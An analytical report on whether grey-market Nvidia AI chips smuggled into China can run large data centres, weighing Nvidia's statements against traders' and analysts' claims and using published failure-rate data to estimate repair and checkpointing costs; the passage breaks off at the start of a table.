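# Can smuggled AI chips support large data centres?

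## What a large AI data centre consists of and what smuggled hardware is

A smuggled AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models that someone has moved into a country in breach of the export law of the seller's country. The term nearly always refers to chips from the American company Nvidia that end up in China, where US rules have kept Nvidia from selling its most powerful products since October 2022. Trade in genuine hardware outside the maker's authorised channels is called a grey market, or a black market when the export itself was illegal. The chips are the same ones that Nvidia sells elsewhere, but their owners get no service from the company. An Nvidia spokesperson, quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), called the use of restricted products without approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".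 Buyers in China keep paying for them anyway. Judging whether smuggled chips can support a large data centre requires knowing what such a data centre consists of and how much of it a smuggled shipment contains.

In 2023 the visible part of this trade was tiny. Ivan Lau, co-founder of the Hong Kong startup Pantheon Lab, was looking for two to four A100s, Nvidia AI chips one generation behind the newest, the H100. Two vendors quoted him HK$150,000 (about $19,150) a card. "They told us straight up that there will be no warranty or support," he said in Reuters' *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips*, published that June. The ten vendors Reuters interviewed could easily get small numbers of A100s, but only one could get H100s. Their customers were mostly app developers, startups, researchers and gamers.

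*Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a more recent market, in chips two generations newer than Lau's A100s. Sellers now offer whole machines with eight chips each, according to *WP*, The Insider's Russian-language summary of a Washington Post report from Shenzhen. In 2023, the research firm TrendForce estimated that a model similar to OpenAI's GPT would need more than 30,000 A100s, whereas Reuters noted that a handful could run complex tasks and improve existing models. Nobody seriously doubts that four chips can be useful without the maker's help, but there is dispute over whether tens of thousands can.

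### From one chip to a whole site

The AI chips discussed in this report are graphics processing units, or GPUs. An AI model's main work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU does many of these multiplications at once, which makes it much better suited to the job than an ordinary central processor (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The relevant GPUs, from oldest to newest, are the A100, H100, H200, B200 and B300.

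Data centres usually buy these chips in servers that each hold eight GPUs, some ordinary processors and very fast internal connections that Nvidia calls NVLink. In a typical server, Nvidia's DGX H200, the eight GPUs have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. That is enough for a model with several hundred billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) at one byte each, so a single server can hold and run quite a large model. Grey-market sellers also usually sell the chips as whole servers.

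A newer format, the rack-scale system or NVL72, is a liquid-cooled cabinet in which fast NVLink connections join all 72 GPUs so that they work as one machine. In a cabinet of ordinary servers, these connections only join GPUs within the same server.

Racks of servers are combined into a cluster, in which a fast network lets many servers share one job. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, its plan for clusters of H100 servers, starts from a block of 32 servers, or 256 chips, in racks that draw more than 40 kilowatts each. Supermicro, which makes servers with Nvidia's chips, sells a block of the same size as a package. Its parts list shows roughly what a cluster needs besides chips: rack enclosures, 12 network switches, cables and power distribution units. For the B300, Nvidia has doubled the block to 64 servers, or 512 chips.

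Larger clusters repeat the block, but the network grows faster than the number of chips. In Nvidia's plan, a cluster of 1,024 chips needs 48 switches. A cluster of 8,192 chips, eight times as many, needs 640 switches, about thirteen times as many, because a third layer of switches has to connect the first two. It also needs 24,576 cables.

A site is the building or campus that supplies one or more clusters with power and cooling. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of these facilities from satellite images, permits and company statements, warns in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that a site can run many jobs in parallel or divide its machines among several users. A site with 100,000 chips may therefore not have all of them working on the same job.

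### Why training asks more of the hardware than inference

Training produces a model, and inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The same chips can do both, but the two differ in how much the chips depend on one another.

In training, a program feeds the model batches of text, code or images and adjusts the model's parameters so that its predictions improve slightly with each batch. To do this on thousands of chips, engineers divide each batch among them, and also divide the model if it is too big for one chip's memory. Each group of chips calculates how the parameters should change based on its share of the batch. The groups then exchange these results over the network, average them, all apply the same update and begin the next step. A step typically takes seconds, and a long run lasts weeks or months.

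The chips repeatedly have to wait for each other during a run, so one slow chip or poor network link slows them all. One failed chip can stop the job. The operators then have to replace the faulty machine with a spare and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run, losing any work done since.

A hardware failure is far less disruptive when inference runs on separate servers. Each server holds a complete copy of the model and answers its own share of the requests. If one breaks, software sends its requests to the others, and the site loses a little capacity until someone repairs the broken server.

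The more servers a job uses, the more likely it is to be interrupted by a breakdown. Suppose each server has a probability *p* of breaking down on a given day, independently of the others. The chance that a job on *n* servers runs all day without interruption is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.001, an illustrative figure rather than a measured failure rate, that chance is 97% for 32 servers and 29% for 1,250. For 12,500 servers it is about four in a million, and the operators should expect twelve or thirteen breakdowns a day.

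If those 12,500 servers were doing inference, the same twelve or thirteen breakdowns would reduce the site's capacity by 0.1%, which its users would be unlikely to notice. The site would still need repairs, because without them it would lose about 31% of its servers in a year at the same invented rate. But that loss would be gradual, whereas the training job would have to restart soon after it began.

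The line between training and inference is less clear in practice. Some models are too big for one server, so a single copy has to run across several servers or a rack, and a fault in one server stops the whole group. Plenty of training is also small. Adapting an existing model to a special purpose may need only one server, which is roughly what Reuters had in mind when it mentioned a handful of A100s. Reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model accordingly, spends much of its computing on generating the attempts, which is effectively inference. The demanding case is a single, tightly synchronised training job on thousands of chips.

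### How large is "large"?

Much depends on the number of chips, so we consider three sizes: 256, 10,000 and 100,000. The last column of the table assumes that all the chips are H100s and compares each size with Meta's Prometheus, the largest site in May 2026, which Epoch AI estimates had about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines an H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100.

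| Chips | Eight-GPU servers | What it corresponds to | Share of the May 2026 record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32 | One block of Nvidia's H100 design | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | A size that few systems exceeded in 2019 | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 12,500 | The largest site in the world in September 2024 | 13% |

The smallest size is a substantial machine for a university or a startup, but no one in the industry would call it a large data centre. The middle size, 10,000 H100s, is a borderline case. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) counts a system as an AI supercomputer only if it has at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it starts up. With Prometheus as the leading system in May 2026, that threshold would be 7,600 H100-equivalents, which 10,000 H100s exceed by only about a third.

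The threshold also keeps rising. In March 2025 the leading system was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, and Pilz and colleagues put it at 200,000 chips, $7 billion of hardware and 300 megawatts of power. Epoch AI estimates that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It also projected that Colossus's successor, Colossus 2, would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July 2026. If it has, the shares in the table shrink by almost a third.

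The largest sites by power in November 2026 were Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. All three sites are in the United States, and known sites in China are much smaller. Epoch AI puts Alibaba's Zhangbei data centre at about 130,000 H100-equivalents as of January 2026. Huawei's Horinger data centre, which runs on Huawei's own chips, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A cluster of 100,000 smuggled H100s would therefore be a major site in China, though modest by American standards.

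Chip counts can mislead because newer chips do more. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that a B300 has 3.54 times the peak processing performance of an H200, on the measure that US export rules use. Ten thousand B300s provide much more computing power than ten thousand H100s, although someone has to connect and run the same number of servers.

### What the US bars and what China allows

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, issued its first rule on AI chips for China in October 2022. It covered any chip that had both a data rate in and out of at least 600 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800. That measure is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The A100 and H100 met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the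 A800 and H800, nearly identical chips with slower connections, which a 2023 revision also barred, as Del Sozzo and colleagues recount. The H200 was banned until December 2025, when the US approved sales to selected customers. The Blackwell series, which includes the B200 and B300, has been banned since its launch in 2024. In November 2026 the Bureau extended its controls to Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in other countries, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These are all American rules, and people inside China may legally buy, sell and repair the chips. Reuters reported in 2023 that buying and selling them was not illegal there, and The Insider reported the same of selling them in November 2026.

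The evidence on repair is more indirect and comes from people doing the work. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by an American hardware-review outlet, describes the Chinese trade as simply a market and found independent repair shops operating in it. Legality does not mean that the authorities leave the trade alone. The vendors of 2023 preferred to avoid the notice of both governments. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, linked a jump in prices to that crackdown and to a customs freeze. A buyer planning to run a data centre for several years has to consider that Chinese policy may change.

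### What normally comes with the hardware

Customers who buy through official channels can also get replacement parts, repair, installation, network design and software support. The warranty usually covers parts and repair. It normally lasts three years, and Nvidia usually replaces a GPU that proves defective in that time, according to BNN Bloomberg's industry sources. Partners can do much of the installation and network design. Supermicro, for example, delivers its 256-chip block as complete racks, with a parts list it has already checked for compatibility. For software, Nvidia offers its own management programs and a support service that covers components and applications.

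A smuggled server lacks all five when it arrives. Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China, and the kind of vendor Lau met does not promise to do so either. Buyers also cannot be sure of getting the right chips, and they have no warranty if they get the wrong ones. Some of the vendors warned in 2023 that sellers were passing off refurbished chips as A100s.

How much each gap matters depends on how long the hardware has been in use and how large the project is. Parts and repair do not matter until something breaks. A buyer may not miss software support at first either, because the support contract is separate from the software, and a server can run without the contract. Installation matters at once, but a single eight-GPU server is one box with its chips already connected, and any competent data-centre technician can mount it and supply it with power and cooling.

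When a data centre is first set up, its size matters most for network design. A single server needs hardly any. A buyer with 256 chips can follow the plan on Nvidia's public website, which concentrates on clusters of up to 128 servers, or 1,024 chips. For larger clusters, Nvidia provides a table of how many switches and cables to expect and asks customers to contact it for the rest, so the owner of 10,000 smuggled chips has to get that help from someone else.

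## The main positions and who holds them

Nvidia says a large data centre built from smuggled chips will fail because only Nvidia can provide the help it needs. Chip traders, repairers and some analysts disagree. US officials often seem to disagree too, but they mostly discuss how many chips have reached China, not whether the chips run well together. A possible middle view is that smuggled chips are good enough for small and medium installations but not for the largest training runs.

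### Nvidia's case that smuggled data centres fail

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that there was no evidence of its chips being diverted to China and that the hardware was too large to smuggle easily (Fortune, 2025). That July the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips had entered China illegally. Nvidia replied on 24 July that data centres made from smuggled products were "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because data centres "require service and support, which we provide only to authorized NVIDIA products" (Newsio, *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a ‘losing proposition’*).

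On 24 July Nvidia had said that it would not help. In its "nonstarter" statement on 25 July, which answered Reuters' questions about repair shops, it made the much stronger claim that only the company and its authorised partners "are able to provide the service and support that customers need", in the wording published by BNN Bloomberg.

In November 2025, US prosecutors charged four people with smuggling hundreds of Nvidia GPUs to China. In response, Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo said that the size and complexity of data centres made "any smuggling extremely difficult and risky" and that Nvidia gave no support or repairs for restricted products (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). TechYes' *Nvidia china smuggling ai chips h200* has a longer quotation, in which Nvidia also repeated its "nonstarter" claim on both technical and economic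 grounds.

By April 2026 a crackdown had made smuggled servers scarcer and more expensive. Nvidia told Reuters that "as systems become increasingly large and complex, unlawful diversion is a recipe for failure", and that the enforcement mechanisms were "rigorous and effective", according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Huang made the technical argument most fully that June, when a shareholder asked him about diversion. He called advanced AI data centres "massive integrated systems that require trusted hardware, software, networking and continuing support", and said that assembling them from smuggled products was "a dead end" (FTV News, 2026).

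Nvidia's emphasis changed in October 2026, after the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300 chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom. Nvidia did not deny the finding. It told Tom's Hardware that governments, researchers and the media had found only insignificant diversion, "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". Nvidia called that "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had, and described smuggling as "a nonfactor" (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*).

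These statements contain three separate claims: that smuggled systems run badly, that they do not pay, and that there are few of them.

| Date | Nvidia's phrase | They run badly | They do not pay | There are few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2025 | "losing proposition" | Yes | Yes | – |
| 25 July 2025 | "nonstarter" | Yes | Yes | – |
| November 2025 | "nonstarter"; smuggling "difficult and risky" | Yes | Yes | Implied |
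| April 2026 | "recipe for failure" | Implied | – | Implied |
| June 2026 | "dead end" | Yes | – | – |
| October 2026 | "drop in the bucket" | – | – | Yes |

The technical and economic claims fit together into one argument:

1. A large AI data centre is an integrated system that needs trusted hardware, software, networking and continuing support.
2. Only Nvidia and its authorised partners can provide the support that customers need.
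3. They provide none for restricted products.
4. A data centre built from smuggled products therefore lacks something it needs, and will not work properly.
5. A data centre that does not work properly will not earn back what it cost.

Nobody disputes that Nvidia withholds its support. Most of the disagreement is over whether anyone else can provide it, and Nvidia has an obvious reason to say they can't. It is also unclear what "needing" support means. A data centre might be unable to start without it, or might start but lose a few percent of its chips each year. The July 2025 statements are compatible with either reading. The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026) interprets Huang as saying that the systems cannot operate at the scale modern AI demands, which would leave open the possibility that smaller ones can work.

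A smuggled data centre that often breaks down can still make money if its owner has no better way to get computing power. Profit also depends on how much the owner paid for it. Nvidia's statements contain no failure rates, costs or examples of a smuggled data centre that failed, so they don't establish that such data centres work badly or that they lose money as a result.

The claim that there are few smuggled chips is largely independent of the other claims. If enforcement stops most shipments, we still don't know how well the remaining chips run. A small percentage can also be a large number of chips. Nvidia did not say what its "one half of one percent" was a percentage of. If it meant the "tens of millions of GPUs" it counted in approved countries in the same statement, a total of 20 million would imply 100,000 smuggled chips, enough for a major site in China.

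Nvidia has also shifted most on this claim. Representative Gregory Meeks told reporters in December 2026 that Huang had called smuggling "a hoax a few months back", according to Hindustan Times' *China says ‘not aware of specifics’*. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was his first public acknowledgement of smuggling, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules and said the leak was far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). His admission does not retract the claim that smuggled chips are useless in a data centre.

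### The case that they already work

The people who handle the hardware make the most direct claims that it works. Industry sources told BNN Bloomberg in 2025 that some of the A100s and H100s in China had been processing data around the clock for years. Sellers also say they can replace some of the support Nvidia withholds. They have openly promoted B200s on TikTok and RedNote, a Chinese social network, and offered testing and after-sales support, according to Digitimes' *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*.

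Others reason from the size of the trade. 3DTested notes that Nvidia refuses to service the chips, but argues that the number sold in China indicates that buyers and sellers have found a way to support them. This argument relies on customers' behaviour and does not require evidence from inside Chinese data centres.

A few people say outright that Chinese companies train important models on banned chips. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told AFP that Chinese vendors were "still using cutting-edge Nvidia chips to train their models", according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, wrote on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, which he called China's top four AI labs, had built their newest models on Blackwell chips.

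DePue's evidence comes from the models themselves. A model starts training with random values. According to TheBlaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026), DePue says that the pattern of these values depends on the exact type of GPU and that traces of it remain in the published model. The claim rests on his own analysis, which other researchers would have to reproduce before it could count as strong evidence.

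Taken together, the case looks like this:

1. Chinese buyers have paid for smuggled Nvidia hardware for years and are still paying for it.
2. They would stop if the hardware did not work.
3. Some of the chips have run for years, and independent firms sell the testing, repairs and support that Nvidia refuses to give.
4. Chinese companies have trained leading models on chips that the US bars from China.
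5. Smuggled chips can therefore support large data centres, and probably already do.

The argument from buyers' behaviour is fairly convincing, since customers might be fooled once, but a trade that lasts for years needs satisfied customers. But we can't infer from this what they use the machines for. A thousand companies that each want one server for inference would sustain the trade as well as one company that wants a thousand servers for a training run. Similarly, the chips that have run for years may have done so in largely separate machines.

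The claims about training do concern scale, but they don't show where the chips were. A Chinese company can train a model over the internet on Nvidia chips in another country, a practice known as offshore compute. Until November 2026 this could be legal. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that a GPU could sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot, one of the companies on DePue's list, had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. Even if DePue's method works perfectly, it identifies the type of chip but not the country it was in. Su's remark doesn't distinguish between training in China and training abroad either.

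The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had trained a major new model in China on thousands of chips that smugglers had taken from data centres abroad. If this is true, it comes closer than anything else to showing that a large smuggled cluster can do demanding work. But the sources were anonymous, and Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen nothing to substantiate such "phantom datacenters" and had received no tips about them.

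### What the arrival of chips can show

US officials are among the most vocal on smuggling, but they mostly talk about how many chips reach China, not whether data centres built with them work. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* cites a Bloomberg report that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's sources said that US officials now think China has smuggled at least that many. In the same article, Daniel Remler, who formerly led AI policy at the State Department, questioned how Southeast Asia could take so many chips if they were not serving customers in China. Epoch AI likewise estimates how many chips arrived, putting the total at 290,000 to 1.6 million by the end of 2025.

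Prosecutors have even less reason to discuss performance, because they have to show that someone exported the hardware illegally, not that the buyer got it running. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chair, Senator Tim Scott, saying at the December hearing that the diversion of advanced chips had jeopardised national security. He presumably assumed that the chips do useful work in China, since they would otherwise pose little threat. His concern is not evidence for that assumption, though it may well be right.

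To support a large data centre, smuggled chips must arrive, work individually, work together in large numbers, and do so reliably enough to finish long jobs. Proof that they meet one of these conditions doesn't show that they meet the next.

Documents that Bloomberg examined in November 2026 show that a company at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre in Shanghai, owned a GB300 NVL72, a rack-scale system that can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Jensen Huang had claimed that such racks were too big to smuggle. A bank accepted this one as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (S$18 million), according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The rack did reach China, but the loan documents don't show how often it breaks down or whether anyone has connected it to other racks.

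The China Telecom discovery provides somewhat more evidence, because Lava found the 32 chips through Nvidia software that data-centre operators install to monitor the health of their servers. Somebody had therefore connected the chips, switched them on and set up the software. But 32 chips is only enough for four ordinary servers, and Lava could not tell where the chips were.

### A middle position

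Much of this evidence would also fit the view that smuggled chips serve small and medium installations but not the largest training runs. No official, company or analyst mentioned so far argues for exactly this, so it is best to treat it as a possible reading of the evidence. It could go as follows:

1. Inference and small training jobs can run on separate servers, so each smuggled server is useful by itself.
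2. Smuggled chips mostly travel as eight-GPU servers, which suit this kind of work.
3. The largest training runs need many thousands of chips to work together for weeks or months, with quick repairs and a carefully designed network.
4. These are the things that are hardest to get without Nvidia and its partners.
5. Smuggled chips are therefore useful in small and medium installations, but cannot support the largest training runs.

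Some evidence supports the claim about how the chips travel. According to Tom's Hardware, sources in The Information's report on DeepSeek said that smugglers and their customers preferred eight-GPU servers to the NVL72. The known amounts at particular sites also tend to be modest. Besides the 32 chips at China Telecom, one company at the Shanghai site disclosed 32 servers with H200s. If each has the usual eight chips, that makes 256, the same as a single block in Nvidia's design for H100 clusters. Local media said the site was designed for up to 800,000 servers, and Bloomberg called the smuggled hardware in the filings just a fraction of what the site's operators would need.

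These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the owners of large clusters have good reasons to hide what they have. The Standard's sources said Chinese technology companies often keep Nvidia hardware off their own books for fear of US sanctions. The Shanghai filings cover only hardware pledged for loans, and Lava could find only servers whose monitoring program was visible from outside. We would therefore expect to see mostly small installations even if large ones existed. The biggest court case also suggests larger installations, since US prosecutors allege that one group diverted about $2.5 billion worth of servers.

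If nobody has built a very large smuggled cluster, this could be because it was impossible or because it was unnecessary. Chinese companies that needed thousands of well-connected chips could rent them in Malaysia or Thailand, with full support and often without breaking US rules, so they had little reason to build large clusters at home with smuggled hardware. The US restrictions of November 2026 on remote use are meant to remove that alternative. Larger smuggled clusters may become more common if the only obstacle was a lack of need, but a technical obstacle would remain.

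The middle position is also closer to Nvidia's than it first appears. Huang referred to "massive integrated systems", which do not include a handful of servers in a university basement. Nvidia might accept that small installations work while insisting that large ones do not. It has not said so in any of the statements above, though, and "nonstarter" does not suggest much room for compromise.

### What each side stands to gain

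Nvidia would like to sell more in China. The country, including Hong Kong, provided about 9% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year 2026, down from 13% the year before, according to The Next Web. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has lobbied the US government to relax its controls. If smuggled chips do not work, smuggling does little damage, and Congress has less reason to pass the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, two bills that would add controls on chip exports. Chinese customers would also have a reason to wait for chips they can buy legally, with a warranty.

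Nvidia also has to worry about blame. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren wrote in March 2026 that the government could no longer rely on "assurances from executives who have a financial stake in the outcome" (Senate Banking Committee, *Senators Banks and Warren Urge Commerce Secretary Lutnick to Suspend or Reconsider*, 2026). At the December hearing, Warren accused Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits for years at the expense of national security. Nvidia, however, told Reuters that any grey-market resale of its products would be "a burden on our business, not a benefit", according to TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*.

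Traders want high prices, so they have an incentive to tell customers that the machines work and that someone will fix them if they don't. Repairers have more mixed incentives, because they benefit if people believe smuggled chips are worth owning, but also if the chips break often. This makes their statements about failures somewhat more believable than a trader's promise of after-sales support.

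Supporters of tighter controls include politicians, former officials and at least one AI company. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, stressed in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* that export controls are important to preserving America's advantages over China. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with Chinese developers, has supported strong controls and warned of smuggling. PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled* reported that Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales". Nvidia also accused it of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic replied that national security was bigger than any single company's interest, according to Fortune.

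These groups' interests do not clearly favour either answer. People who want tighter controls can cite working data centres built with smuggled chips as proof that the current rules are too easy to evade. If those data centres fail, the same people can say that the controls are succeeding and should continue. Nvidia has a similar problem. Huang has called export controls a failure, which is easier to argue if China gets the chips anyway and uses them well.

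Any of these parties could be right despite their interests, and Nvidia knows more than anyone about what its hardware needs. But Huang said there was no evidence of diversion and later admitted that smuggling was happening, so his assurance that the quantities are trivial needs independent support. His technical argument can be checked against what is known about the hardware.

### The disputed questions

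The positions come apart on six questions:

1. Can independent repairers fix smuggled chips quickly enough, and find enough parts, to keep a large cluster running?
2. Can engineers join servers from many different sources into one fast cluster without Nvidia's help?
3. Do power and cooling limit what the owner of smuggled chips can build in China?
4. Does the software keep working without Nvidia's support, and could anyone switch the chips off from a distance?
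5. How many smuggled chips have reached China, and how many of them work together in one place?
6. Is a smuggled server worth its price, given how much useful work its owner can expect from it?

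## Whether large clusters can be repaired without the manufacturer

Nvidia's argument against smuggled data centres depends mainly on its refusal to repair them, so it matters how much repair a large cluster needs and who else could do it. Meta, ByteDance, IBM and several research groups have published figures on what breaks in their clusters and how often, but nobody has done so for a smuggled cluster. The best available method is therefore to take these published failure rates and ask how an owner without a warranty would cope with them.

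### What breaks

The GPUs in an eight-GPU server are modules on a shared baseboard, which carries the NVLink connections between them. Each GPU module contains a processor and several stacks of very fast memory. The server also has memory modules, drives, network cards, power supplies and fans, and cables connect it to the network switches.

GPUs and their memory caused most of the unexpected interruptions when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 interruptions in 54 days, of which faulty GPUs caused 148 and GPU memory caused 72. Network switches and cables caused 35, and power supplies caused three. The paper attributes 58.7% of the interruptions to GPU problems, but the GPU-related causes it lists add up to 268 interruptions, or 64%.

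In a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, GPU memory had become the largest cause of interruptions, at 23%, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). Devices on the servers' internal PCIe connections came second at 18%, and faults in the GPUs' computing circuits had fallen to 7%. Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions. Network links also rarely fail. Alibaba's monthly failure rate is 0.057%, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). At that rate, a cluster with 10,000 links would lose about six a month, and any technician can replace a cable.

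Many faults do not require a new part. Nvidia's driver software reports them as numbered error codes. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which documents a South Korean training run on 504 B200s, lists the remedy for each code that appeared. If a GPU drops off the server's internal connection, the operators reboot the server. NVLink faults require resetting the GPU, and some memory errors require only restarting the program. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that the most frequent problem on IBM's Vela cluster was a PCIe link that had slowed down, and that a reset fixed at least 95% of these cases.

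GPUs can also repair their own memory by switching from a faulty row of cells to a spare one, but after eight uncorrectable faults in the same bank of memory, the owner has to replace the GPU. Some GPUs fail with less warning. One B200 in the Korean cluster corrected faults in 254 rows over about 55 days without reporting a serious error. Then its server stopped detecting it, and the operators replaced it.

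A slow GPU can cause more trouble than a dead one, which stops a training job at once and so alerts the operators. When IBM was training a model on 768 GPUs, the job suddenly slowed to about a third of its speed. The engineers checked all 96 servers and found that one had a power fault and had cut its GPUs from 400 watts to about 150 to protect them. This slowed the whole job because the other 95 servers had to wait for that one at every step.

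The worst faults produce wrong numbers without any error message. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions of this type to seven servers, after investigations that took from several hours to several days. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, found that Nvidia's own diagnostic tool caught only 70% of such faults, and its engineers wrote additional tests themselves (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*). So Nvidia's tools don't fully solve this problem, and a capable customer can do some of the diagnosis without them.

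### How often large jobs stop

The 419 unplanned interruptions to Llama 3's training amount to one every 3.1 hours. Later papers often give 2.8 hours, which also includes 47 planned stops. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Its staff had to intervene substantially only three times, and automated software handled the other interruptions.

If chips fail independently of one another and at a constant rate, the time between interruptions of a job is

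*M* = *m* / *n*,

where *m* is the mean time between failures for one chip and *n* is the number of chips. Llama 3's figures give an *m* of about 50,700 hours, or 5.8 years. This is not how long an H100 lasts, because it charges every interruption to a chip, including those due to cables and software bugs. It is simply the number that makes the formula work for jobs of other sizes.

Other operators' figures give very different values of *m*. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, down from about 3.8 for Llama 3. ByteDance reports that, in two jobs on 9,600 GPUs of the H100's generation, its system resolved 155 incidents over three months and 94 over one month, not counting deliberate restarts. The worst figure, which *TrainMover* (2024) cites from Meta, is 7.9 hours between failures for a job on only 1,024 GPUs.

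| Source of the figures | Chips in the job | One interruption every | Years per chip (*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, cited in *TrainMover* | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 0.9 |
| Lablup, B200s | 480 | 56 hours | 3.1 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 | about 2.6 hours | 9.5 |
| Wan and colleagues | 9,600 | 8 to 14 hours | 8 to 15 |

We calculated the last column, assuming eight GPUs per server. The operators did not all count the same things, so small differences mean little. But the gap between 0.9 and 15 years is too large for counting differences alone to explain. It suggests that how people run a cluster matters a great deal, perhaps more than the chips do.

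When Meta trained OPT-175B, a model it released in 2022, it spent 56% of the training time dealing with failures, according to a survey that *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites. The run used only 992 A100s and needed more than 105 restarts. Meta was an important customer with full access to Nvidia, so a warranty did not prevent these problems. Two years later, Meta kept 16 times as many chips busy for more than 90% of the time. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of newly introduced AI chips whose availability rose from 86.3% to 98.3% within months as its operators improved how they detected and handled faults.

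Wan and colleagues' results are the most relevant to China. Up to 97% of ByteDance's training time was useful, which shows that a Chinese company has the necessary skills. The chips were not necessarily smuggled, since Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's H800 until 2023 and could rent chips abroad.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines 855 days of error records from Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. Its GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time, or about seven minutes of downtime a day for each. One fault in a GPU's control processor took a server out of service for 23 hours, although a reboot fixed it. A memory fault persisted for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it. A careless owner of smuggled chips would have the same problems, but a warranty would not have helped with either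 fault.

Cui and colleagues found that GPU memory was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU, but Meta found that memory was the leading cause of interruptions. This may be partly because Cui and colleagues' main results are for the A100 and the A40, a less powerful Nvidia chip. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that H100s have memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s, so experience with one generation of chips may not predict how reliable the next will be.

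### What the interruptions cost

A training job loses time in three ways. It pauses to save checkpoints, it has to repeat the work done since the last checkpoint, and it takes a while to restart. Frequent checkpoints reduce the second loss but increase the first. If a save takes *d* and the job saves at intervals of *T*, then saving costs a share *d*/*T* of the time. An interruption destroys half an interval's work on average, which costs *T*/(2*M*). The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at

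*T* = √(2*dM*).

The two losses then add up to √(2*d*/*M*). A restart time of *R* adds *R*/*M*.

Lablup estimates that saving a checkpoint took 18 to 32 seconds on the Korean cluster, so 30 seconds is a reasonable value for *d*. For *R* we use ten minutes, which is about what Meta needs at 100,000 chips and is optimistic for a less practised operator. At Llama 3's failure rate, a job on 10,000 chips would stop every 5.1 hours, or 18,240 seconds. The best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 30 × 18,240) = 1,046 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Saving and repeated work would each take up 2.9% of the time and restarts 3.3%, for a total of 9%.

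| Chips | Interruption every | Best checkpoint interval | Time lost | Time lost at twice the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
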